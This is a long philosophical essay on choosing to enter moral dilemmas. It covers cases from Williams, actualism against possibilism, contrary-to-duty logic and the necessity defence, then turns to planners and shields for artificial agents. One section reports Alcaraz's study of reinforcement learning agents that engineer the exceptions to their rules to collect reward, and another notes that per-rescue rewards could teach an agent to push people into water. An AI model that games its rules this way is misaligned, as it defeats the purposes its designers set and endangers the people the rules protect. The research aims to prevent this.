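Bernard Williams described a case of this kind in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he cannot find a job, so his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster.

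A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He objects to *negative responsibility*, the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do ourselves. This idea would make George's decision depend on how keen another man is on weapons research. Williams finds it absurd to ask people to set aside a conviction they have built their lives on because somebody else's plans have changed the utilitarian calculation. He calls this demand an attack on their *integrity*, because it cuts them off from the convictions behind their actions.

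Williams thinks integrity can sometimes be outweighed. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept. He suggests it may matter that the villagers are real and present, while the victims of George's research are hypothetical or far away.

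Another difference, important for roles, is that Jim would have to do one terrible thing, while George would have to go to the laboratory every day. George would also do good there only by doing his job badly, since the benefit of hiring him is that he lacks enthusiasm. He might have to spend years working half-heartedly and hiding it from his employer. A triage doctor, by contrast, does the most good by doing her job well.

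Critics might say that George cares more about his own clean hands than about the people the weapons could kill. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams argues that this charge of self-indulgence is fair only if the agent is motivated by too much concern for his own virtue and too little for what is needed. He contrasts a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts to live up to his image of himself as a great Tristan. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, for example by abandoning someone who depends on them because they like to think of themselves as serving humanity.

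By Williams's test, George shows integrity if he refuses because of what the weapons do to people. But then he can't ignore that his refusal will speed up the research. He can answer this objection if refusing frees him to do something more effective, such as campaigning to close the laboratory. If he does nothing further, his motive may be admirable, but the people he is worried about will be in more danger than if he had taken the job. We can use the test to judge whether George is self-indulgent, but not whether he should refuse.

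### Who would take the post instead?

If a doctor decides not to work in triage, a colleague will have to choose between the same patients, so her decision should depend only on how their choices would differ. A doctor who would choose more carefully than her colleague prevents harm by accepting the role, even though she will sometimes have to let a patient die.

But people seldom know who would replace them. Suppose the weapons research would advance by one unit a year with George, by three with his rival, and not at all if the post stayed empty. If q is the chance that the laboratory would otherwise hire the rival or someone like him, the expected advance without George is 3q. George slows the research by taking the job only if q is more than one third. In Williams's story q is 1, but a real George would have to rely on the word of a man who wanted him to accept. And if many chemists refused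 such jobs, together they might lower q, even if each refusal seemed pointless by itself.

The argument from replacement could also excuse almost anything. A kind man could join a death squad because the next recruit would be crueller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tadros has defended joining a war one knows to be unjust in order to make one's own side fight with more restraint. The entry replies that a single recruit could hardly restrain an army enough to make up for the wrongs he would have to commit or condone, since he would be under constant pressure to kill people he has no right to harm. This seems right about a private, but a general might have enough influence for the argument to succeed.

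Scrupulous people may not keep their scruples, either. Nick and de Wijze describe Tillyris's view that wrongdoing is a permanent part of political life and that politicians have to get used to it. If Tillyris is right, the candidate Walzer preferred for his scruples may have few left by his second term, and may then be no better than the rival he defeated.

### Conditions for accepting

The first condition is that the agent can endorse the role's purpose. Aid workers in refugee camps in the Congo have found that armed groups exploit the food and medicine they bring. If they leave, they abandon people who are suffering, and if they stay, they may help to prolong the fighting. They can still accept the work, because its purpose is to help refugees and any prolonging of the fighting is an unwanted consequence. George, however, rejects the laboratory's purpose. To accept the job, someone in his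 position would need a realistic plan to end the work or greatly reduce its harm. A leader who inherits an unjust war might continue it briefly if that were the only way to withdraw without leaving innocent people exposed.

The agent should also have good evidence that it would do better than whoever would otherwise get the post. The mere possibility that someone worse would get it is not enough. When judging the evidence, the agent should allow for bias from its own ambition and need for a salary.

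Third, it should be willing to do what the role will probably demand, and say beforehand what it will refuse to do. Williams treated political office differently from George's case partly because citizens rely on politicians for results, and can know that achieving them will involve distasteful acts. A candidate who accepts that trust and then puts avoiding such acts first has misled them. But no role permits everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hiring a debt collector does not authorise him to torture debtors, and that more general moral duties can override the duties of a role. In one Californian case, a university counsellor learned that a client planned to kill his former girlfriend and broke confidentiality to tell the police. They did little, and the client killed her. A court later held that the counsellor should also have warned the woman or her family.

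A fourth condition is that the agent must answer to somebody else for what it does. Walzer criticises Max Weber's picture of the politician who suffers inwardly for his crimes, because such a politician sets his own penalty. He prefers Albert Camus's play about Russian assassins who kill for a just cause and accept execution for it, although he admits that politicians with dirty hands rarely face an executioner. Neil Levy objects that it is wrong to punish people who had no innocent option. Politicians could earlier have stayed out of office innocently, but if they were right to take it, punishing them for doing so would be strange. Requiring them to explain the decision publicly and compensate the victims would avoid this difficulty while still letting others decide what the politicians owe.

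An agent that keeps meeting the same dilemma should use its position to make that dilemma rarer, by changing its own role or the circumstances. For example, a minister has a poor excuse for claiming every year that a wrong was necessary without ever trying to change what makes it necessary.

An agent that meets all these conditions may accept the role, but usually has no duty to. Walzer's right to avoid terrible choices lets a doctor choose dermatology over triage when other doctors are willing to do triage. If she were the only doctor for miles, it would not let her walk past a bus crash to avoid deciding whom to treat first.

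## Does it matter how the agent will act in the dilemma, and why it went in?

In the sum for the mountain pass, h stood for the harm that even the best choice does, which assumes that a driver who skids will make that choice. But some drivers panic, and some would rather hit a person than wreck the van. Drivers who know this about themselves have to decide at the fork whether to take it into account. Other drivers might choose well in the conflict but have a bad reason for risking it, such as hoping it will release them from a duty.

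### Professor Procrastinate

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper that the student will soon present to employers. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get an excellent job. If she declines, the student will ask somebody else, get mediocre comments and end up with a second-rate job. If she agrees and doesn't write them, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would put it off and never do it.

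The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to the philosopher Holly Smith. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made a version of it famous in 1986. There are two main views about what the professor ought to do:

- *Possibilists* think an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action it could follow over the rest of its life. The best course is to agree and write the comments, so Procrastinate ought to agree.
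- *Actualists* think an agent ought to choose the option that would turn out best, given what the agent would actually do next. If Procrastinate agreed, the student would get no job, so she ought to decline.

Both sides can accept that Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but they disagree about whether she should plan around her own future failure as she would around an unreliable colleague.

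An agent approaching a dilemma can be in the same position. Suppose the pass is icy and the chance of a skid is 5%. One walker is on the left of the bend and eight are on the right, and if the van skids, it will kill everyone on the side it hits. The driver could steer left and knows that this is the lesser wrong. But a rock wall on the left would wreck the van, and the driver would steer right to save the van. The cargo is insulin, and the detour again raises the patient's risk of dying by 30 percentage points.

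| Course of action | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Take the pass and steer left in a skid | 0.05 |
| Take the detour | 0.30 |
| Take the pass and steer right in a skid | 0.40 |

Possibilists would tell this driver to take the pass, because the best available course begins that way. Actualists would recommend the detour, because taking the pass would actually lead to the worst of the three.

Few people can predict their own behaviour with certainty. If w is the chance that the driver would steer right, the expected deaths from taking the pass are 0.05 × (1 + 7w), which is less than 0.30 as long as w is below about 71%. An actualist can therefore keep the earlier calculation, but h must now mean the harm the agent can expect to do rather than the harm of the best choice.

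### Objections to both views

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. If a hundred drivers like this one took the pass, about forty walkers would die, even though the drivers could have steered left. About thirty patients would die if the drivers took the detour instead.

Possibilists reply that the driver has an unconditional obligation to take the pass and steer left, and may also have a conditional obligation to take the detour if the driver would otherwise steer right. They say something similar about advice. A friend who knows Procrastinate well should tell her to decline, but Fred Feldman, a possibilist, argues that it doesn't follow that she ought to. He imagines a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right, even though he ought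 to.

This reply brings the two views closer in practice, since both can now imply that the weak driver should take the detour. They still differ on whether a driver who does so has failed the patient, and I think the possibilists have the stronger argument on that point.

The patient can fairly complain that the driver could have delivered the insulin at little risk to anyone but cared too much about a van to do it.

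Actualists have trouble explaining that complaint, since on most versions of their view the driver had no duty to take the pass. The driver's selfishness removes a duty that a careful driver would have. Actualism can also require terrible acts. Suppose a murderer who kills nobody today would freely choose to kill ten people tomorrow, but would kill nobody tomorrow after killing one person today. Actualists have to say that the murderer ought to kill someone today, even though the murderer could kill nobody on either day.

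Jackson and Pargetter tried to avoid the first problem by letting obligations depend on which options we compare. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and write the comments if the options are whole courses of action. She can't do both, but this is not a genuine dilemma. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they point out that if she agreed and wrote the comments, it would no longer be true that she would fail to write them, which was the reason for declining. She would then have done everything she ought to do.

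Jackson and Pargetter's version requires giving up a principle that most people find obvious, that anyone who ought to do A and B together ought to do A. Marcus and Williams gave up the converse, that anyone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. Jackson and Pargetter's version is also hard to use at the fork, because it implies both that the driver ought to take the detour and that the driver ought to take the pass and steer left, but not which of these to do.

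Possibilists can also be too lenient. Suppose an afternoon on a skid-training course would stop the driver from steering right. A possibilist has no reason to require the course, because the driver could steer left without it. An actualist would require it, because it would change what the driver does. This seems a clear advantage for actualism, since agents can often do something about weaknesses they foresee.

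### What the agent can settle in advance

Douglas Portmore's *securitism* is an intermediate position. Portmore counts a course of action as a real option only if the agent can secure it now, by forming some intention and having permissible attitudes. If Procrastinate would write the comments if she firmly decided today to do so, she ought to agree and make that decision. If she would fail to write them whatever she decided today, she ought to decline.

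The restriction to permissible attitudes rules out some odd ways of securing a result. In one of Portmore's examples, a man can ensure that he eats a healthy dinner instead of pizza only by irrationally convincing himself that his life depends on it. He has no obligation to hold that belief, so he is not obliged to secure the healthy dinner.

If deciding at the fork to steer left would make the driver do so in the skid, the driver must make that decision and take the pass. Otherwise, the driver should take the detour. This is sensible advice for a planner, because it accepts a weakness only when the planner can't correct it.

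Vessel (2016) objects to Portmore's securitism in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several opponents share the criticism that an agent whose vices are strong enough to defeat every resolution still escapes obligations that a better agent would have. Securitism may still require such an agent to do something terrible because that is the best it can secure.

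Jacob Ross raises another problem, using the example of Sally, a woman of excellent character whom kidnappers will corrupt. Whatever she intends today, she will kill someone in five years, and the best she can do now is ensure that she kills one person instead of two. On Portmore's view, it is now permissible for her to kill one person then. But when the time comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone, and will be obliged to. Ross concludes that an agent should treat as fixed only what is not up to it when it acts. A driver who predicts at the fork that they would steer right in the skid has a reason to take the detour, but the prediction does not make it permissible to steer right if they do end up skidding.

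### Duties that begin with a violation

"If you won't steer left, take the detour" is an instruction for someone who is going to fall short. Logicians call a duty that tells an agent what to do once it has violated another duty a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. Such duties are common in ordinary life, but they are surprisingly difficult to state in a formal system. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives roughly as follows:

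1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g mean that Jones goes, t that he tells his neighbours he is coming, and O that something ought to be so. The sentences then naturally translate as O(g), O(g → t), ¬g → O(¬t) and ¬g. The first two imply O(t), so Jones ought to tell his neighbours, but the last two imply O(¬t), so he ought not to. Standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, does not allow both.

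Rewriting the second or third sentence removes the contradiction but makes the rewritten sentence redundant. If the second becomes g → O(t), it follows from the fourth, because in this logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, translations tend to be inconsistent or to break some other plausible condition, such as the independence of the four sentences.

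One popular response ranks possible situations from best to worst. In the best ones, Jones goes to his neighbours and tells them he is coming. In the best of those where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them he is coming. The two duties no longer clash, because each concerns a different set of situations. Won argues in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* that this approach, now the orthodox one, still has difficulty representing contrary-to-duty obligations. Thomason and a co-author think the paradox has resisted solution because it combines several problems, including how to formalise conditional duties and how the meaning of "ought" shifts with context.

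A planner doesn't need to wait for logicians to agree, because the ranking already shows why someone who should not be on the pass still has duties there. The driver with the souvenirs ought to have taken the detour. Once on the pass, the driver ought to go slowly and, in a skid, steer towards the one walker rather than the eight. Taking the pass was still wrong even if the driver meets these later duties, which the earlier violation does not weaken.

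Smith used the same idea to reconcile the two verdicts about Procrastinate. In the version where deciding today would be enough, Procrastinate's primary obligation is to agree and write the comments. If she isn't going to do that, her secondary obligation is to decline. This seems to describe the weak driver best too. A driver who will steer right should take the detour, but doing so still fails the patient if the driver could have resolved to steer left.

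### Emergencies of one's own making

Weak drivers would prefer not to face the conflict, but Bart was counting on it. He promised to phone Betty because he foresaw an accident that would release him from the promise. Criminal courts see more serious versions of his scheme, because an emergency can excuse or justify what would otherwise be a crime.

The *necessity defence* allows someone to break the law to prevent a greater harm, for example by burning a field to stop a forest fire from reaching a town. The Model Penal Code, a model statute on which many American states have drawn, calls this a choice of evils. Under the Code, anyone who was "reckless or negligent in bringing about the situation" cannot use the defence against a charge for which that fault is enough for guilt. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* section follows the Code closely.

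Suppose the driver with the souvenirs recklessly takes the icy pass, skids, and kills one walker to avoid killing eight. Under the Code, the driver could plead necessity against a charge of killing the walker on purpose, but not against a charge of reckless killing. The driver with the insulin might not have been reckless, because the Code counts a risk as reckless only if it was unjustifiable. A court would therefore have to consider whether the driver was right to take the pass in order to decide whether the defence is available.

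Many states are stricter. DeGirolami's *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* (2009) found that the most common rule was New York's, which allows the defence only if the emergency arose through no fault of the defendant. Colorado excluded anyone whose conduct helped to cause the emergency, even innocently. The Code's drafters objected that such a rule would deny the defence to a man who broke the speed limit to get his pregnant wife to hospital.

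The Code does not mention people who create an emergency on purpose. Read literally, it would treat them better than people who create one carelessly. DeGirolami thinks it makes more sense to read the Code as barring the defence whenever the defendant's fault in creating the emergency matches the fault the offence requires. No state that had considered the question allowed the defence to someone who created the emergency on purpose.

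Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, argues that withholding the defence punishes the wrong act. He imagines a man who wants to burn his enemy's farm and starts a forest fire that threatens a town, so that he will be justified in burning the farm as a firebreak. Once the fire is burning, everyone should want him to make the firebreak. Denying him the defence would give him less reason to save the town and would allow the farm's owner to lawfully stop him. It would also make it a crime for him to burn the field, even though a neighbour who helped him would be acting lawfully. Robinson would therefore treat the firebreak as justified and punish the man for starting the fire, taking into account what he intended when he started it.

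Robinson also has a case very like the driver's, in which a speeding motorist has to choose between hitting two pedestrians and damaging a grocery store. Swerving into the store is justified, but the motorist is still liable for recklessly damaging it, because the speeding created the risk. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that most theorists take this general approach, although the law usually bars the defence. Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no theoretical problem here. If we judge culpability separately for each act, a person can be culpable for creating an emergency and blameless for how they respond to it.

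DeGirolami disagrees. In his example, Joe, who may have stabbed his girlfriend Jane, drives her to hospital while drunk. He thinks that whether the drive was justified depends partly on Joe's role in causing the emergency, because calling an act justified means saying that it deserves no punishment. DeGirolami proposes a presumption against the defence, which Joe could challenge with evidence that the harm he prevented clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he risked.

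The separate judgments that Robinson and Alexander recommend are more useful to an agent deciding what to do. Joe needs to know whether to drive, and the need to save Jane's life should decide that, however she came to be bleeding. If his earlier guilt made the drive wrong, he would have a moral reason to let her die. DeGirolami's view is more plausible as an account of how much credit Joe deserves.

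### Agents that trigger exceptions

Artificial agents can also exploit the conditions that release them from a rule. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies this in agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, a version of the video game Pac-Man, the agent may not eat ghosts, except that it may protect itself by eating an orange ghost right next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts, even though the exception was meant as a last resort. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they would be allowed outside.

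Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. A norm is "defeated" when an exception to it applies. An agent that then acts against the norm has not technically violated it, but counts as avoiding it unless it has one of two excuses:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent had no route to its goal that complied with the norm.
- The agent defeated the norm on the way to a legitimate goal, by a route that was itself compliant, and could not have reached that goal without defeating it.

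Alcaraz holds an agent responsible for defeating a norm if it chose an action that made the defeat more likely than another available action would have. The formal definition is worded more loosely, but Alcaraz's explanation makes this intention clear. The system stores the fact that the agent was responsible and uses it later, so it can trace a fault back more than one step, which Naumov and Yew's principle of blame could not do for the driver on the pass.

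Alcaraz built six small test environments, in which every action has a single, certain result. They differ in whether the agent itself defeats the norm, whether it has a fully compliant route to its goal, and whether it has a second goal that it can reach only by defeating the norm. Alcaraz then compared an agent that simply maximises reward with three remedies. Each remedy ranks the agent's aims in strict order, so that a lower aim matters only when the higher ones are tied:

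- **Lex** first minimises outright violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then seeks reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two aims before reward, which are to reach as many goals as possible and to comply with norms even when something else has defeated them.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C, but excuses an agent that defeated a norm while taking the best compliant route to another goal.

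| Test case | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement because the road is blocked, and has no other route | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The same car has a longer legal route | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| An energy system uses too little shared power so that it may buy and store more | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The system uses less because it is sharing with neighbours, and may then buy more | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
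| A tram waits for extra passengers so that it will be late and may speed | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The tram waits at a busy stop, but can make up the time legally | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The reward-maximising agent behaved correctly in one case out of six, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. When a method ranked two routes equally, Alcaraz recorded the worse one. People may dispute the judgment behind the fourth case. Alcaraz thinks an agent that has shared its power may also use the exception to buy more. Anyone who thinks it should share and leave the exception alone will prefer Lex-C, which does that.

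These results show that the remedies can implement the definition in simple settings. They are weaker evidence that the definition is right, because Alcaraz designed the cases around the definition's own conditions. Alcaraz notes that the correct route may be different when actions have uncertain results, as on the pass, and that the method does not cover agents that defeat norms for one another. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to specify which outcomes count as goals.

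The definition does not directly include motives, and Alcaraz leaves agents' intentions to future work. Suppose one energy system shares its power because the neighbours need it, and another shares only because this will let it buy more. Both take the same route, so both would be acceptable under Lex-O. By contrast, Alcaraz says that someone who adopted a dog during lockdown did nothing objectionable if they wanted one anyway, which makes the motive decisive.

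### Does a bad motive make it wrong to go?

A driver carrying insulin dislikes the shopkeeper in the busy street, which is his best route, and hopes the traffic will close up so that he has an excuse to block her door. If he needed a good motive to permissibly take the street, he would have to take the detour, and the patient would wait an extra hour because of his spite. That seems wrong. He should take the street, and if the traffic closes up, he should stop across the door and keep the crossing clear, like any other driver. His motive makes him a worse person than a driver who would be sorry to block the door, but it doesn't change which road he should take.

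Now suppose the van is empty, he has no errand, and he drives down the street only to get his excuse. This is wrong, but we can explain why without mentioning his spite. Nothing of value depends on the trip, so nothing justifies even a small risk to the shopkeeper. A driver who took the same street out of idle curiosity would also lack a justification, although he would deserve less blame.

An agent planning a route can therefore ask whether it would still have sufficient reason to go if the conflict did not release it from any duty. The driver with the insulin would still have sufficient reason, but the tram that waits in order to speed and the man who starts the forest fire would not. Release from a duty should not count as part of v, the good that the agent would lose by staying out of the dilemma, because the duty exists to protect somebody else.

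But an intention can be part of what makes an act wrong, as when someone makes a promise they don't intend to keep. Bart wronged Betty when he made his promise, because he led her to rely on a call he expected to miss. Defenders of double effect would add that an agent may not aim at a harm as a means, even when an agent with a better aim could permissibly cause the same harm.

Motive also matters as evidence of what an agent will do next. The driver who hopes for an excuse may stop across the door when he could have stopped somewhere else, or drive slowly until the traffic closes up. If he knows this about himself, he is in much the same position as Procrastinate. He could take the street and behave well there, and if he can resolve to do so, he should go. If he can't, he has to count the extra harm he is likely to do as a reason against taking that route.

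## Can a machine look ahead and rule out states where its duties conflict?

A driver who expects to steer badly in a skid can take the detour and never learn whether they would have. The designer of a self-driving van could build the same precaution into its planning program. The program would search a map of everything that might happen on the journey, find the states where the van's duties conflict, and rule out any action that led to one.

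### Marking states backwards

Suppose the journey has five states: the fork, the pass, the detour, the skid and the town. At the fork the van can take either road, and on either road it can only drive on. To begin with, suppose also that black ice makes a skid on the pass certain and that the detour is perfectly safe. The planner then works in two stages:

1. It marks every state in which no action satisfies all the duties. Here that is only the skid, because steering either way hits a walker.
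2. It works backwards, marking each state from which every action leads to a marked state, and repeats this until there is nothing new to mark. The pass gets a mark because driving on leads to the skid. The fork does not, because the van can still take the detour.

The first stage is the test for dilemma states from *Acting for the Right Reasons*. That paper's design has no second stage, so the machine can recognise a dilemma only once it is in one.

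A *shield* is a component that removes forbidden actions from an artificial agent's options before the agent chooses. At the fork, the shield would remove "take the pass" and leave the detour. The van would then never skid, so nobody would need to predict how it would steer if it did.

The marks are only as reliable as the list of duties used to make them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of Intel's proposed safety rules for self-driving cars into a formal logic of obligation and found that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident. A planner that treated those rules as a complete list of its duties would not flag the states leading up to such an accident.

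The map also has to record what the agent has already done. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, someone ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, and if they don't go today, they ought to go tomorrow. If they have also promised to be elsewhere tomorrow, they will be in a dilemma state tomorrow only if they don't visit today. A planner that recorded only the date and the person's location could not distinguish that state from the one where they had already visited.

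Finally, the method treats all dilemmas alike. In the busy street, the van may have to stop either across the shop door or on the crossing. Both violate a duty, so the planner marks that state just as it marks the skid. It would then send the van on a long detour to avoid inconveniencing a shopkeeper. To prevent this, the designer would have to decide beforehand which conflicts are grave and mark only those.

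### When a skid is only possible

The black ice made the example easy. If the chance of a skid on the pass is only 1%, driving on usually leads to the town, and it is no longer obvious whether to mark the pass. The detour also carries some risk, say a 0.001% chance of the same kind of skid.

The planner can work backwards with probabilities instead of marks. The chance of a skid is 100% for a van that is already skidding and zero for one parked in town. On the pass it is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. At the fork, the planner takes the lower of the figures for the two roads, because the van can choose between them. The planner then needs a rule for turning these figures into marks, and the choices are the three that Huemer considered for absolute prohibitions:

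| State | Lowest possible chance of a skid | Any risk counts | Only certainty counts | More than 0.1% counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skid | 100% | Marked | Marked | Marked |
| Pass | 1% | Marked | | Marked |
| Detour | 0.001% | Marked | | |
| Fork | 0.001% | Marked | | |
| Town | 0% | | | |

The shield leaves the van with no options at the fork if any risk counts, and gives no warning until the van is skidding if only certainty counts. The 0.1% limit produces the result most people would want for souvenirs, but only because someone set it between 0.001% and 1%.

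Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, discusses similar limits on how many people a delivery agent may push into a river or let drown. Setting both limits to zero may make every action impermissible. A designer could instead allow the agent to let one person drown but push no one. That setting may look technical, but it would settle a moral question by giving the duty not to harm people priority over the duty to rescue them.

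The right limit also depends on the goal. A limit of 0.1% would send the insulin the long way round too, however many patients died waiting, because the map contains nothing about patients. To set a different limit for insulin, the designer has to weigh the delivery against the risk to the walkers, as the driver did, because the shield can only enforce the limit that results.

The designer must also say what period the limit covers. As with the deliveries to three patients, a van can satisfy a limit on every journey and still exceed it over a year.

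### Inevitable collision states

Robotics engineers look ahead for crashes in a similar way. An *inevitable collision state* is one from which every path the vehicle can follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts the definition to aircraft. An aeroplane flying up a narrow valley may be well clear of the ground but have too little room to turn and too little power to climb out, so it will eventually crash. If it has room to circle, it is not in an inevitable collision state, because it can follow a safe path indefinitely.

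The pass covered in black ice is the moral counterpart of that valley. While the van is still on the road, it has not violated any duty, but it will violate one whatever it does. The ordinary pass, with its 1% chance of a skid, differs because it has a path that leads safely to town.

Other people's movements make the calculation harder. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) contrasts an obstacle that moves at a constant speed in a straight line with one that pursues the vehicle. A planner can calculate exactly where the first will be, but the area the second could have reached grows over time. A planner that allowed for every movement a pedestrian could make would therefore find almost nowhere safe. Given the probability that pedestrians will move in each direction, it can instead compute a path's overall chance of collision,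 but someone must again decide how large a chance is acceptable.

A robot on wheels can often avoid collisions by stopping, but an agent with duties to help people can't count on being able to stop without violating a duty. If the van stopped at the fork for good, it would never hit a walker, but it would fail the patient who needs the insulin.

### Apparent dilemmas

A program that marks a state as a dilemma assumes that its map lists every action available there. It can check them all in a small simulated world, but on a real road it may have overlooked a way to satisfy every duty.

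*Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018) develops this point, building on a 2014 blog post by Daniel Hicks. It defines a *moral quasi-dilemma* as a situation in which every course of action the agent is aware of violates some moral requirement. A course that satisfies all the requirements may or may not exist. To know, the agent must either find one or rule out every possible plan, and the latter is rarely feasible.

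In Kasenberg and colleagues' main example, someone is in the cab of a train heading towards five railway workers. The brakes have failed. A switch would send the train onto another track, where it would hit one person, and there are about ten seconds left to use it. The cab is full of other buttons and levers, one of which might stop the train. Kasenberg and colleagues think an agent should look for a way out before it accepts a violation, and that an agent that treats a solvable problem as a dilemma is certain to do wrong unnecessarily.

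The agent also has to know when to stop looking. Suppose each second of searching has a 5% chance of revealing a way to save everyone. Nine seconds of searching would give about a 37% chance and do no harm, as long as the switch still worked afterward. If the agent searched for the whole ten seconds, four more people could die than if it had thrown the switch. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore say that an agent needs a mechanism that ends the search while there is still time to carry out the best plan found so far.

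Some searches require only thought, but others require the agent to act, which can make matters worse. Pulling an unknown lever might speed the train up. Shouting and waving at the workers is very unlikely to hurt anyone, so Kasenberg and colleagues suggest it may be obligatory. Their other example is a military drone that could kill a terrorist before he murders twelve people, but would also hit four civilians nearby. If the drone's program compares only firing and not firing, it will miss the option of drawing him away from the civilians. Whether that would work depends on what he is thinking, and the drone might have to try it to find out.

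Kasenberg and colleagues did not build or test such an agent, and they admit that deciding which plans are worth considering is notoriously difficult. But their argument gives a planner a good reason to start early. In a skid, the driver has about a second to think of a third option. At the fork, the driver can safely spend several minutes considering snow chains, a slower speed or a phone call to a pharmacy on the other side of the mountains, and some of these might remove the conflict altogether.

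### Ranked duties on a bridge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* described how an agent could handle conflicts between its duties but left testing for later. Lisa Dargasz, one of the paper's authors, then built a prototype for a master's thesis. The prototype delivers a parcel in a small grid world, where one bridge joins two shores. A person walks across the bridge, and the agent pushes them into the river if it moves onto their square. Another person walks along the far shore and sometimes falls in. Neither can climb out without help.

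The agent's duties are *default rules*, which link a fact to an obligation that other rules can override. Under one rule, if somebody is on the bridge, the agent must not push them into the water. Under the other, if somebody is in the water, the agent must rescue them as quickly as possible. When both rules apply and no next move satisfies both, the agent follows whichever rule ranks higher. If it has no ranking yet, it picks one at random.

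The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge", which was a program in these experiments but could be a person. If the agent does something wrong, the judge reports what the agent should have done and the fact that made this obligatory. For example, if the agent waits at the bridge while someone is drowning, the judge reports that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was in the water. The agent adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it just acted on.

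The rules determine what the agent should do, and three neural networks control how it does it. One delivers the parcel, one carries out rescues, and one predicts which moves would push someone off the bridge. When the duty not to push applies, the third network acts as a shield, blocking those moves. When the duty to rescue prevails, the rescue network takes control. Dargasz rewarded the rescue network only when nobody was left in the water, because a reward for each rescue would probably have taught it to push people in so that it could rescue them.

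The judge ranked rescuing people above not pushing anyone into the water. Dargasz considers this reasonable because the judge didn't know how long people could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push someone in. In fact, on the first map, people drowned after 15 steps and a collision always pushed them in. After training the networks, Dargasz gave the agent 100 episodes of feedback, from which it learned both rules and the ranking.

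Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by multi-objective reinforcement learning, using a method developed by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The second agent has no explicit rules. It learns a single policy that earns as much total reward as possible from deliveries, rescues and not pushing people, with the moral rewards weighted heavily enough that the best policy puts them first. Each agent then completed 1,000 test episodes:

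| Result | Ranked duties | Multi-objective learning |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes in which the agent rescued everyone | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with ranked duties pushed someone in each of the 44 conflicts it detected and at no other time, exactly as the judge had taught it. But the pushes were unnecessary. The multi-objective agent found that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move on and still reach the other person in time.

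Both agents rescued everybody who fell in, so the difference in the number of rescues is less important than it looks. The multi-objective agent had learned where the person on the far shore would fall, and it went there and waited. The other agent had no reason to go near the water until someone fell, and it often delivered its parcel before that happened.

### Did the better agent learn too much?

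Dargasz argues that the multi-objective agent did well for the wrong reason. It had adapted to the drowning time and the dangerous spot on one map, and both would be different at a real river. The agent with ranked duties could not base its priorities on these details, because the judge did not know them.

A further experiment supports the first half of this argument. Dargasz trained both kinds of agent on a map with two bridges, then moved the dangerous spot from the shore to one of the bridges. The multi-objective agent completed a rescue in only 61 of the 791 episodes in which someone was in the water. The agent with ranked duties still tried to rescue people, but it succeeded in only 99 out of 396 because its rescue network kept heading for the old spot. Dargasz could fix this by retraining the rescue network alone, whereas the multi-objective agent needed a new moral weight and complete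 retraining.

The ranked agent also worked on a larger map with three bridges and four people walking about. It delivered every parcel and completed rescues in 568 of the 577 episodes in which someone was in the water. It was not compared with the other method on this map, because the program that calculates that method's moral weight had not finished after two hours.

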